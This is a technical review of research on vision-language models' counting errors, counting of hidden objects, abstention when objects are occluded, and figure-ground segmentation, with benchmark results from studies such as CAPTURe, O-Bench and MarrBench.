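In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) place the fault in the output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for each word. They drew one to nine coloured shapes on a 9-by-9 grid and trained linear classifiers on the vectors of five VLMs. The classifiers were nearly perfect when they used the last token's vector from the last layer. LLaVA-OneVision's own answers, which the output layer computes from that same vector, were 30 points less accurate.

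The classifiers may have had an easier task than the model. The test set has 17,496 pictures, made from 729 arrangements, each drawn in 24 combinations of shape and colour. Unless the researchers kept all versions of an arrangement together when they divided the data for training and testing, a classifier could have learned an arrangement drawn with red stars, recognised it when drawn with blue circles, and got the number right without any general representation of quantity.

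Retraining only the output layer of each model is a better test, because the researchers trained it on different shapes and arrangements from the ones they tested. Average accuracy on the drawings rose from 61.0% to 78.1%, and InternVL3 gained the most, 21 points. That is a big improvement from changing a single layer, but accuracy should have come close to 100% if the last vector had contained the count in a form that works for any arrangement. Some patterns also remained after retraining, such as higher accuracy with nine objects than with seven or eight, and the researchers conclude that these originate deeper in the model.

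In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) also attribute counting errors to the language model, but their results suggest that information about the count is lost before the output layer. They trained linear probes at three points in several older VLMs, using drawn scenes with one to four objects, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Probe on encoder (%) | Probe on projector (%) | Probe on language model (%) | Model's answer (%) |
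| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The probes on the language model's final vectors did no better than the models' answers, so a new output layer would have had little additional information about the count to use. Alghisi and colleagues may have got a different result because they used a different vector. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors over all the tokens, which can obscure a count that the model holds mainly at the last token.

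They blame the encoder for errors about spatial arrangement, although they found a fault later in the model for some other tasks. When they asked whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, probes on the encoder were right only about half the time, while LLaVA-1.5's answers were right 63% of the time.

### Interference between similar objects

A different explanation for counting errors is that the model fails to keep objects apart in the first place. To tell a picture of a red square and a blue circle from one of a blue square and a red circle, a viewer has to join each colour to the right shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell et al., 2024) uses it to explain these limits.

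In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that VLMs bind features using spatial indices, which are internal labels for an object's position that don't depend on its appearance. They traced binding errors to failures of these indices. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studied such errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a search task, such as detecting whether a picture contains a green T among green Ls and red Ts. Each wrong letter shares a feature with the target, so its representation partly overlaps with the target's. These overlaps interfere with one another in the model's attention layers and cause errors.

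If the same interference occurs in counting, the model could merge two similar objects or attach features to the wrong one, and the total would be wrong before the model tried to state it. The Go boards hardly test this, because each stone has its own token and position code, and the model needs only the stone's colour to decide whether to count it.

Alghisi and colleagues' experiments with distractors partly fit this account. They asked seven models to count large magenta circles and added other shapes to the pictures. Average accuracy fell by 14.0 points with small red stars, 19.3 points with large magenta stars and 23.1 points with large red circles. Distractors that shared more features with the targets reduced accuracy more. However, each picture had only one kind of distractor, so a single feature was always enough to exclude it, such as colour for the red circles. A picture with both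 red circles and magenta stars would test binding more directly, since the model would need colour and shape together.

El-Shangiti and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with interference, because we would expect identical objects to be the hardest to keep apart if shared features were the main problem. Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly in 90.6% of their drawings where all the shapes were identical, but in only 67.0% of those where the shapes varied and the colour was the same. The smaller models showed no consistent disadvantage for identical objects either.

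### Repairs, and whether they work on photographs

The best results for these repairs come from drawings, where objects are simple, separate and fully visible. Alghisi and colleagues also retrained the output layer on 3,000 photographs and tested it on 480 others.

| Model | Drawings, before (%) | Drawings, after (%) | Photographs, before (%) | Photographs, after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
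| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

The average gain was 17.1 points on drawings but only 4.5 on photographs. The researchers suggest this is because photographs are more complex and the training set had too few examples of some objects. More of the errors on photographs may also come from earlier layers missing small or partly hidden objects, which a new output layer can't restore.

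El-Shangiti and colleagues tested steering only on drawings, and it would not work as a repair because it requires knowing the correct answer. To correct errors, they instead used a probe that predicts from the vector at the last token whether the model's answer is wrong. When it predicts an error, the program tells the model that its answer is definitely wrong and asks for the correct count. They tested this method on the CountBench photographs with at most nine objects and compared it with asking again every time.

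| Model | First answer (%) | Asked again if the detector predicts an error (%) | Always asked again (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2-1B | 40.2 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| InternVL2-4B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 72.9 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.9 | 88.6 | 89.0 |

These gains are larger than those from retraining the output layer, but they seem to come mostly from the second attempt, since always asking again worked about equally well. The detector mainly saves computing time. It was more useful on some of the drawings. With mixed colours and shapes, always asking again lowered InternVL2-1B's accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, whereas asking again only when the detector predicted an error raised it to 31.8%.

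Another approach is to change how much the language model attends to the image. Le and colleagues' training penalty had mixed results, and *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* changed the attention weights without any training. Doubling the weight of every image token in every layer cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on drawings with textured backgrounds from 33% to 7%, and Kimi-VL's from 32% to 16%. When the researchers forced nearly all of Qwen's attention onto the image, it got every drawing wrong.

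A more selective version did less harm. The researchers used SAM 3, a program that outlines objects, to find the tokens that contained part of an object. In the late layers only, they then doubled the weight of those tokens and halved the weight of the background. Qwen's accuracy rose from 33% to 35% on the drawings and from 22% to 26% on photographs from FSC-147, a counting benchmark. Kimi-VL's accuracy fell from 32% to 30% on the drawings and from 16% to 14% on the photographs.

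The photograph scores are consistent with a sample of about 50, which would make Qwen's 4-point gain a difference of two photographs. The method also needs a program to outline the objects first, and counting those outlines would be simpler.

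## Objects behind a panel: counting under occlusion

Every stone in the Go-board pictures is in plain view. In ordinary pictures, objects often block the view of others, which can make three different demands on a model that counts:

- Some objects are partly hidden, like a car whose front half sticks out from behind a van. The model has to recognise the visible half as a car and count it once.
- Some are wholly hidden but implied by what is visible. A block on the third level of a stack has two blocks beneath it, even if other blocks hide them.
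- Some are hidden, and nothing visible implies how many there are. A cloth over part of a pile of coins could cover five coins or none. The right answer is that the total is unknown, but at least the number of coins in view.

### Continuing a pattern behind a box

*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models count objects when some are completely hidden. Each picture shows objects in a regular arrangement, such as a grid or a circle, with a black box over some of them. The model has to give the total, assuming the pattern continues behind the box.

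The benchmark has 924 photographs from FSC-147 and 1,250 drawings. The researchers used GPT-4o to find photographs with regular patterns in FSC-147, then checked the results and placed a box over part of each pattern by hand, leaving enough visible to infer the rest. The photographs show 61 objects on average, 14 of them behind the box. The drawings show 5 to 15 dots or squares, with about three hidden. Every picture also has a version without the box.

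For each picture, the error is the gap between the model's answer *a* and the true total *t*, as a percentage of their sum:

$$\text{error} = 100 \times \frac{|a - t|}{a + t}$$

The researchers then average this over all the pictures.

A correct answer scores 0, and a response without a usable number scores 100.

Suppose 20 cans stand in a grid of four rows and five columns, and the box covers a block of six in one corner, two rows high and three columns wide. The 14 visible cans include two complete rows and two complete columns, so the size of the grid is clear.

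- An answer of 14 suggests that the model counted the visible cans and added nothing for the hidden ones. Its error is 6 / 34, or 17.6%.
- The correct answer, 20, suggests that the model continued the pattern. But multiplying four by five is enough to get it, so the model need not represent six separate cans behind the box.
- An answer of 18 has several possible causes. The model may have inferred only four hidden cans, missed two visible ones, or taken the grid for three rows of six. The error is 2 / 38, or 5.3%, in each case.

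In one written answer, GPT-4o described 20 bread rolls as a 4-by-4 grid and gave a count of 16. For a photograph of 42 nuts, it multiplied six by six and added nine for the hidden section to get 45. It seems to have counted some hidden nuts twice, since multiplying the sides of the whole grid already counts them.

Pothiraj and colleagues tested four models from 2024:

| Model | Photographs, uncovered (% error) | Photographs, covered (% error) | Drawings, uncovered (% error) | Drawings, covered (% error) |
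| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |

Three students counted the objects in 100 covered pictures from each set, with errors of 3.8% on photographs and 0.9% on drawings. The models' average errors on the same pictures were 26.8% and 15.0%.

All four models did worse with the box, but most of their error on the photographs was present even without it. On the drawings, a model that counted the visible objects perfectly and ignored the hidden ones would have an error of roughly 16%, judging by the average numbers of objects. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had lower errors than that, so they must have raised their counts to allow for hidden objects in many of the drawings.

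Some totals also came up too often. When a drawing had 13 objects, GPT-4o answered 12 in 32 cases and 13 in only seven. Pothiraj and colleagues point out that objects often come in dozens and that 12 objects can fill a grid, while 13 can't fill one with more than one row.

### Seeing, inferring and adding

To find out which step failed, the researchers gave three of the models extra help with the covered photographs. In one condition, the prompt listed the coordinates of the visible objects, so the model still had to infer the hidden ones and add them. In another, it listed the coordinates of all the objects, so the model only had to count the list. In a third, an image generator, FLUX.1 Fill, replaced the box with a prediction of what was behind it.

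| Model | No help (% error) | Visible positions (% error) | All positions (% error) | Filled-in image (% error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| InternVL2 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 29.3 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |

For GPT-4o, these differences suggest that about 5.6 points of the error come from misperceiving the visible objects, 6.3 from inferring the hidden ones incorrectly, and 2.9 from miscounting the list. InternVL2 still had an error of 17.5% when given every position, so more than half of its original error could come from counting. This division is approximate because coordinates also make the pattern easier to infer, since objects in the same column have nearly the same horizontal position. Some of the improvement attributed to seeing the visible objects may therefore come from easier inference of the hidden ones.

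The filled-in images helped Qwen2-VL most, but its error stayed above the 19.0% it had on the original uncovered photographs. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the filled-in images. The generator sometimes continued the pattern incorrectly, so these results depend on how accurately it filled in the images as well as how accurately the models counted.

Recognising the pattern was not the main obstacle. When the researchers asked whether a covered drawing showed a rectangle, a triangle or a circle, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time and Qwen2-VL 86.4%. But when they asked only for the number of hidden objects in the photographs, the errors were 26.1% for GPT-4o, 32.9% for Qwen2-VL, 75.8% for InternVL2 and 96.8% for Molmo. Part of the increase arises because the same miscount produces a larger percentage error when the count is smaller. In the cans example, inferring four hidden cans instead of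 six is a 20% error in the hidden count but a 5.3% error in the total. This effect can't explain Molmo's 96.8%, which is close to the worst possible score.

The researchers also tested CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects. They used the 149 photographs from FSC-147's test set because CountGD had been trained on other FSC-147 pictures. Its error rose from 3.2% without the box to 10.3% with it, which was still lower than the VLMs' errors. Giving the VLMs CountGD's count improved their answers, but overall they would have been more accurate if they had repeated that count without trying to add the hidden objects.

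There seem to be no published CAPTURe scores for 2026 models. These models probably make fewer errors on visible objects than earlier models did, though even the best average on *HoloCount* (2026), a general counting benchmark, was 76.9%. It is harder to say whether they are also better at inferring hidden objects. The closest evidence is the low scores on BabyVision's block-counting task, but that task also requires understanding a three-dimensional stack.

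### Irregular scenes

A regular pattern makes the hidden number predictable, but it also lets a model succeed by extrapolating, for example by multiplying rows by columns. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Visible Evidence* that this may be less reliable in natural scenes, where objects have no regular arrangement. Pothiraj and colleagues chose patterns because nobody could reasonably be expected to infer what the box hides in a random arrangement, such as a pile of coins. Both points seem right. CAPTURe tests whether a model can work out a hidden number from a pattern, which is a useful ability but different from perceiving a car behind a van.

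Arib and colleagues built CountOCC to count hidden objects in irregular scenes too. It is an extension of CountGD, not a VLM, and takes a picture, the name of the object and usually some marked examples. Other programs first estimate which regions contain something that blocks the view. CountOCC then discards the feature vectors for those regions and reconstructs them in three steps:

1. It puts a learned placeholder vector at each hidden position, and the placeholders exchange information through attention.
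2. The placeholders take in information from the visible parts of the picture.
3. They take in information from the object's name and the marked examples.

CountOCC counts objects from the completed set of vectors, without ever painting the missing pixels. During training, a second copy of the encoder processes the same picture without the black box and supplies the target vectors. If *ẑ* is the reconstructed vector at a hidden position, *z* the target and Δ the difference between them, the training minimises

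$$L_{\text{rec}} = 0.3\sum_i\left[\sqrt{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2+\epsilon^2}+\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2+1-\cos(\hat{z}_i,z_i)\right]$$

where ε is a tiny constant. The first two terms penalise distance from the target, and the rest penalises pointing in a different direction. Another part of the training encourages CountOCC to attend to the same places with and without the box.

The researchers covered about 25% to 35% of the objects in FSC-147 pictures and in drone photographs of car parks (CARPK). They also used CAPTURe's photographs and KINS, a set of street photographs in which cars and people block one another from view. To separate the effect of the new design from that of the training data, they also trained the original CountGD on pictures with covered objects.

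| Pictures | CountGD (average error, objects) | CountGD trained on covered pictures (average error, objects) | CountOCC (average error, objects) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSC-147 with boxes | 14.42 | 13.39 | 11.49 |
| CARPK with boxes | 9.28 | 6.29 | 4.87 |
| CAPTURe photographs | 14.97 | 11.37 | 10.70 |
| KINS street photographs | 31.77 | 14.31 | 10.73 |

CountOCC had the lowest error on all four sets, but on three of them most of the improvement came from training on covered pictures. Reconstruction contributed more on FSC-147. An average error of almost 11 objects is still large for a street photograph.

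CountOCC's result on CAPTURe is weak evidence because its training data probably included many of the photographs. It was trained on FSC-147, and only 149 of CAPTURe's 924 photographs come from that dataset's test set. Arib and colleagues also tested CountOCC on a different selection of photographs, 822 of the 924, so its error of 15.0% on the CAPTURe measure can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 14.8%.

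On the FSC-147 test pictures, the average error for the hidden objects alone fell from 18.16 with the original CountGD to 5.80 with CountOCC. This supports the claim that CountOCC estimates hidden objects, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reconstruction and how much from training on covered pictures. On uncovered FSC-147 pictures, CountOCC was slightly less accurate than CountGD, with an average error of 7.02 objects instead of 5.74.

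Filling in the missing pixels worked less well than reconstructing the vectors. When the researchers used an image generator to fill in the covered parts of the car parks and then ran CountGD, its average error was 9.33 cars, no better than its 9.28 on the covered pictures.

Arib and colleagues also discuss pictures in which the hidden number is ambiguous. CountOCC predicted the correct number for a regular stack of toilet paper and an irregular arrangement of food, but it predicted three hidden seagulls where there were four, and five hidden stamps where there were four. Arib and colleagues describe its count as an estimate based on the surroundings and learned regularities, which cannot recover a number that the picture doesn't determine. Such an estimate can be useful for predicting a harvest, where errors may average out over many pictures. But even if CountOCC had predicted four hidden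 seagulls, that would not have shown that it had detected the fourth.

### Partly hidden objects

When an object is partly visible, the picture contains direct evidence of it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, introduced O-Bench to test how well VLMs use such evidence. They took photographs in which an object was completely visible, generated a second object, and pasted it into the foreground. They therefore knew exactly what each pasted object hid. In some pictures the pasted object hides nothing, so a model can't succeed by always reporting an occlusion.

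O-Bench has 1,365 pictures and 4,588 multiple-choice questions. Three volunteers answered 500 questions each, and Liu and colleagues tested 22 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best:

| Question | Guessing (%) | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one named object partly hide another? | 50.0 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50.0 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
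| Which description fits the complete object? | 25.0 | 91.3 | 66.3 | 51.1 |
| What follows from its complete form? | 25.0 | 84.0 | 51.1 | 37.4 |
| How much of it is hidden? | 25.0 | 79.0 | 32.5 | 32.1 |

Most models missed more than half of the partly hidden objects. This matters more for counting parts than for counting whole objects, since a car with a hidden bumper is still one car. When asked how many tires a partly hidden truck has, only two of the 22 models chose the correct answer, 12. Across the 165 questions of this type that involve numbers, the models averaged 34.1%.

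To answer the question about the truck, a viewer has to count the visible tires and infer the hidden ones from knowledge of how trucks are built. On VLMBias, the same kind of knowledge led models to report four legs when five were visible. To count accurately, a model therefore has to use its expectations only for the parts it can't see.

Heavier occlusion made the complete object harder to describe. Average accuracy fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least two-fifths was. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their overall scores by only about five points. These are models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not describe current ones. (MarrBench also has questions about hidden structure.)

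### When the number is unknown

A picture can narrow down a count without determining it exactly. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) gives the example of a stack of coloured cubes, some of which are hidden in every view provided. Two red cubes are certain to be visible from the left, and two more cubes could also be red. The right answer to "How many red cubes are visible from the left?" would therefore be "between two and four". Another view can sometimes determine the exact count. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, models receive two views of a block structure, and the second usually shows the blocks hidden in the first.

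*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer "Cannot determine" when too much of an object is hidden. In its computer-generated rooms, furniture stands between the camera and a target object. The questions are about the target's position, depth or size rather than counts, and "Cannot determine" is the correct answer when less than 5% of the target is visible.

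| Model | Correct when the picture gives enough evidence (%) | Chose "Cannot determine" when the target was hidden (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 |
| Random guessing | 32.3 | 23.3 |

The models did well when asked whether the target was visible, so they often had the information they needed to decline to answer. Asking GPT-5-mini to check visibility first raised its correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. The 5% threshold may make the models look slightly worse than they are, because a visible sliver can sometimes reveal roughly where an object is.

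*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains pairs of simulated videos. The outcome is clear in one video of each pair and impossible to determine in the other. In 202 of the pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome. When given no instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models tested declined to answer these hidden cases between 0.3% and 23.7% of the time, and GPT-5 Pro declined most often.

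Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro permission to say "I don't know" raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 30% to 83%. These figures cover all the benchmark's unanswerable questions, including some with false premises. The share of answerable questions it declined rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Much of the problem is therefore a tendency to answer regardless, which a simple instruction can partly correct.

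Pramono and colleagues also trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to distinguish answerable videos from unanswerable ones, and tested them on a different set of videos. The best probes scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, but this is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results. Shifting the model's internal vectors along a direction associated with missing evidence made it decline to answer more or less often, depending on which way they were shifted. The model can therefore represent relevant information that its answer does not reflect, as also happens when probes recover counts from models that answer wrongly.

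Training data could lead models to decline to answer more often without special instructions. For this purpose, *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) includes 926 visual questions that can't be answered, 410 of them because something is hidden or not visible. Too much of this training could make a model refuse even when a pattern determines the total, which would make it worse at CAPTURe.

A direct test for counting under occlusion would use two pictures with the same 14 visible coins and black box, arranging the coins in a clear grid in one and scattering them at random in the other. The right answer might be 20 for the grid, where the pattern indicates how many coins are hidden, and "at least 14" for the scattered coins. A model that answered 20 both times would be estimating from how densely the coins were packed. Telling whether hidden objects can be inferred also matters outside benchmarks,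 for example when a person may be hidden from a camera.

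## Outlines: whether models know where an object ends

Counting objects, or inferring what they hide, depends on separating them from their surroundings. A VLM could fail at this separation in the vision encoder, in the language model, or only when it has to mark the outline.

### Figure and ground in the encoder

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 25 vision transformers, the type of network that most VLMs use as encoders, using photographs that each show one main object. For every layer of every encoder, the researchers trained a linear probe to label patches as figure or ground. On new photographs, the best layer of every encoder gave at least 95.8% accuracy. Guessing from a patch's position alone gives 79.8%, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Encoders with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the separation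 comes from training.

A probe could succeed by recognising textures, such as fur in front of grass. To rule this out, the researchers kept the outlines but filled the regions with random textures or plain colours, then tested the same probes without retraining them. In some pictures they also split the figure into two textures, so a change of texture no longer marked the edge of the object.

Most encoders still did well, but so did a simple rule that was given the correct regions and picked the figure by its area. It scored 94.4% on the retextured pictures, higher than nine of the encoders. The researchers therefore drew random shapes surrounded by ground, with sizes and positions chosen to make such rules unreliable. In another set, a curve divides the picture in two, and the convex side, which bulges outward, counts as the figure.

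| Encoder | Photographs (%) | Random textures (%) | Surrounded shapes (%) | Convex regions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEiT-3, large | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.0 |
| CLIP, large | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 68.5 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 97.4 | 95.7 | 91.9 | 62.7 |
| FlexiViT, base | 95.8 | 85.8 | 78.7 | 55.5 |
| Best simple rule | 92.4 | 94.4 | 72.1 | 55.0 |

The surrounded shapes provide the best evidence that encoders use shape, since all 25 encoders did better than the simple rules on them. Most encoders also show a weaker preference for the convex side. Both cues also influence people. Symmetry, whose effect on people is disputed, had no clear effect on the encoders.

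When the researchers trained new probes on the convex pictures themselves, accuracy rose to between 87.9% and 97.7%. An encoder can therefore represent which side bulges outward without treating that side as the figure.

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, tested BEiT, an encoder that learns by filling in missing patches. They covered parts of dart-shaped figures so that either a convex or a concave completion would fit. BEiT reliably preferred the convex one. The choice remained ambiguous through the early and middle layers and resolved abruptly in later ones. Weakening a single attention head in the first layer shifted the preference towards the concave completion.

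Many encoders, including some that VLMs use, therefore carry figure-ground information before any language model receives the image tokens. According to *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), LLaVA models use a CLIP encoder and Idefics3 uses one from the SigLIP family, while the Qwen models have their own encoders, which are not among the 25.

However, the probes test whether a patch lies inside or outside an object, not exactly where the object ends. The researchers left out every patch that contained both figure and ground. A teaspoon handle ten pixels wide can't fill a 16-pixel patch, so the test would leave out every patch showing it.

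### From the encoder to the language model

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that figure-ground information also reaches the language model. They studied value vectors, which hold the information that an attention layer copies from one token to another. They trained linear classifiers on these vectors to separate foreground from background, using only five labelled pictures at a time. They scored the classifiers by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share as a percentage of the area that either covers.

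In LLaVA-OneVision, the classifiers scored 24.2% on the image tokens entering the language model and 26.2% on the best value vectors inside it. Across several segmentation tasks, scores peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. The original SigLIP encoder, before its training as part of the VLM, scored 27.3%. VLM training may therefore have removed some of this information from the encoder, although the differences are small and 26.2% is the best result from many layers and attention heads.

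With suitable training, a VLM can turn its image tokens into a map of the objects. *DenseMLLM* (2026) does this with a SigLIP 2 encoder and a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model first names the categories in the picture, then labels each region with the category word that scores highest at its image token. It needs no separate network for drawing outlines.

A VLM without such training may make little use of what its encoder represents. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* looked at 83 cases in which altering the picture hardly affected Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on the encoders of six VLMs distinguished altered pictures from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' answers rarely changed. That suggests the failure occurs after the encoder, though some of the alterations may have been irrelevant to the question.

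### Drawing without access to the pixels

Asking a VLM to draw an object's outline tests whether it can use figure-ground information. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets 54 such tasks for agents, which are VLMs that work in several steps with tools. It is named after David Marr, who described vision as a progression from edges to surfaces to objects.

If an agent's code can read the pixels, it can run a standard edge detector, and a good outline then shows only that the detector works. MarrBench prevents this as follows:

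1. The picture stays on a separate computer. The agent can request views of it, including enlarged crops, changes in contrast and a labelled coordinate grid. These views go only to the model's vision encoder.
2. The agent writes a program that draws the answer, for instance by filling a polygon whose corners it has read off the grid. The program runs where there are no pictures and no vision models.
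3. The agent can look at its drawing laid over the picture and revise the program.
4. The benchmark runs the final program again in a fresh environment without images and scores only that result. An automatic check rejects programs that contain an encoded picture.

Anything in the drawing that depends on the picture must therefore have passed through the model's encoder and into the program it wrote. This rules out help from image-processing software, but the model's memory and programming skill can still affect the drawing.

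Each task has two to five checks. A check gives full basic credit when the error is below one threshold and none when it is above a second, higher threshold, with credit falling linearly in between. For example, if the thresholds were one and five pixels, an error of three pixels would earn half credit. Checks of exact pixel geometry make up 70% of the total weight on average.

| Model | Edges | Grouping | Hidden structure | All 54 tasks |
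| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.7 | 80.5 | 46.5 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.5 | 73.5 | 47.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.1 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.9 | 47.4 | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 |

(All scores are out of 100.)

Gemini's score of 80.5 on grouping is impressive because three of the seven tasks involve camouflage, glass and mirrors. Camouflage removes the usual contrast between figure and ground, while glass and mirrors show the colours and textures of other things. The other four tasks include separating individual objects and dividing objects into parts.

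The best score was only 48.7 on tasks about hidden structure, such as completing partly hidden objects and drawing the floor plan of a room behind its furniture. A perfect score may be impossible, because the correct answers for computer-generated scenes come from the scene itself and can include details that the picture does not determine. Some errors may therefore be reasonable guesses, as with counting objects behind a panel.

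All ten models did better on coarse checks, which test roughly whether the right content is there, than on pixel checks. The top three earned 72.1% to 84.7% of the available credit on coarse checks and 60.4% to 67.4% on pixel checks. For example, in a microscope image of 11 glands, Gemini, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol traced all 11, and their marked areas had an IoU of 81% to 83% with the correct ones. Their scores still ranged from 39.7 to 65.0, because the scoring also depends on how accurately they traced each gland. Qwen3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips and scored 3.5.

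Coarse checks should be easier than pixel checks, and the size of the gap depends on where the researchers set the thresholds. However, conventional image-processing programs with access to the pixels scored about 2 points lower on coarse checks than on pixel checks in the same tasks.

### The drop on real pictures

The models scored much lower on the 14 tasks with real pictures than on the 40 with computer-generated ones. Gemini scored 40.8 on the real pictures and 73.8 on the generated ones, while Claude scored 25.4 and 72.4. One explanation is that the models separate figure from ground less well when lighting, texture and clutter are natural.

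The two sets also differ in subject matter. Five of the 14 real tasks come from scientific datasets, including images of cells and of blood vessels in the retina, which untrained people also find difficult. Conventional programs scored higher on the real pictures (24.3) than on the generated ones (13.5), but for 13 of the generated tasks the researchers had rejected scenes that such programs or simple rules could handle. That selection could explain much of the reversal.

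Real outlines may also be harder to draw with a program. For each generated task, the researchers had a program that drew the correct answer without seeing the picture and scored 100, so every generated task could be solved with code. No such program exists for the real pictures. Gemini's programs contained 486 numbers on average, enough for at most 243 corner points at two coordinates each. That is enough to outline a table but not a network of branching blood vessels. On retinal vessels, the best agent scored 18.8, while a specialised network that labels pixels directly scored 97.5.

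### Sight, memory or drawing

The MarrBench scores are based on few pictures. Of the 54 tasks, 49 have a single input, and each model attempted each task once. Gemini's 7-point lead over Claude on grouping could come from one task on which it scored 49 points higher. The top three models' overall scores are too close to rank reliably, but their lead of more than 22 points over Qwen3.8-Max is harder to attribute to chance.

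An agent can also draw a bad outline for reasons unrelated to sight. It may get a coordinate wrong between reading it and writing it into the program, and MarrBench keeps only the agent's most recent views available. The agent may also run out of time. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its first code after 53 steps on average, in tasks that mostly allowed 60, and submitted an answer in only 25.9% of them. If an agent doesn't submit an answer, the benchmark scores its last program. Doubling the time and token limits for 13 runs that had timed out raised models' overall scores by no more than 1 point, so time alone explains little. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether the loss arises in perception, memory or programming.

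Three other experiments help separate these causes. The first gives a model an easier way to draw. In *LLMSeg*, Hamdi (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash find the object a request describes, put a box around it, and list control points for a smooth curve or a polygon along its edge. Ordinary code then fills in the shape. Next, the program overlays the outline on the picture and has the model identify and redraw the parts that are wrong, up to eight times.

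Redrawing raised the IoU from 64.6% to 71.5% on 200 ReasonSeg questions, which require some reasoning to identify the object, and from 58.2% to 65.8% on a larger set of 779. The picture stayed the same, so some of the original errors came from misplacing points or not checking them. When Gemini instead directed SAM 3, the specialised outlining program, it scored 62.0% on the first set and 63.2% on the second. SAM 3 usually had a small advantage on shorter descriptions of objects.

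These results show that a general VLM can draw useful outlines, but small outline errors have little effect on IoU for large objects. If an outline runs 5 pixels inside the edge of a disc with a radius of 100 pixels, the IoU is still 95² / 100², or about 90%. If it runs 2 pixels inside each edge of a long spoon handle 10 pixels wide, the IoU falls to about 60%.

The second experiment suggests that drawing itself is difficult for the models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Paint What You See*, asked 25 models to copy a picture stroke by stroke. Both the original and the unfinished copy stayed in view, so the models did not have to remember either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a similarity of 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1, but filling the canvas with the original's average colour would have scored 0.534. The edges in Gemini's copies had an IoU of only 5.3% with those in the originals,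 while a program trained to paint reached 28.1% under a similar stroke limit.

Most models' copies stopped improving early, and some got worse with more strokes. But painting is harder than tracing, because each stroke requires 13 numbers for its path, width, opacity and colour. A model that can't control all of these might still be able to locate the edges.

The third experiment involves no drawing. Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, divided pictures into small regions of similar colour and texture. Starting from one region, they repeatedly asked the model which neighbouring regions belonged to the same object, and joined those it chose.

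| Source of the judgments | IoU (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 81.8 |
| SAM | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 21.6 |

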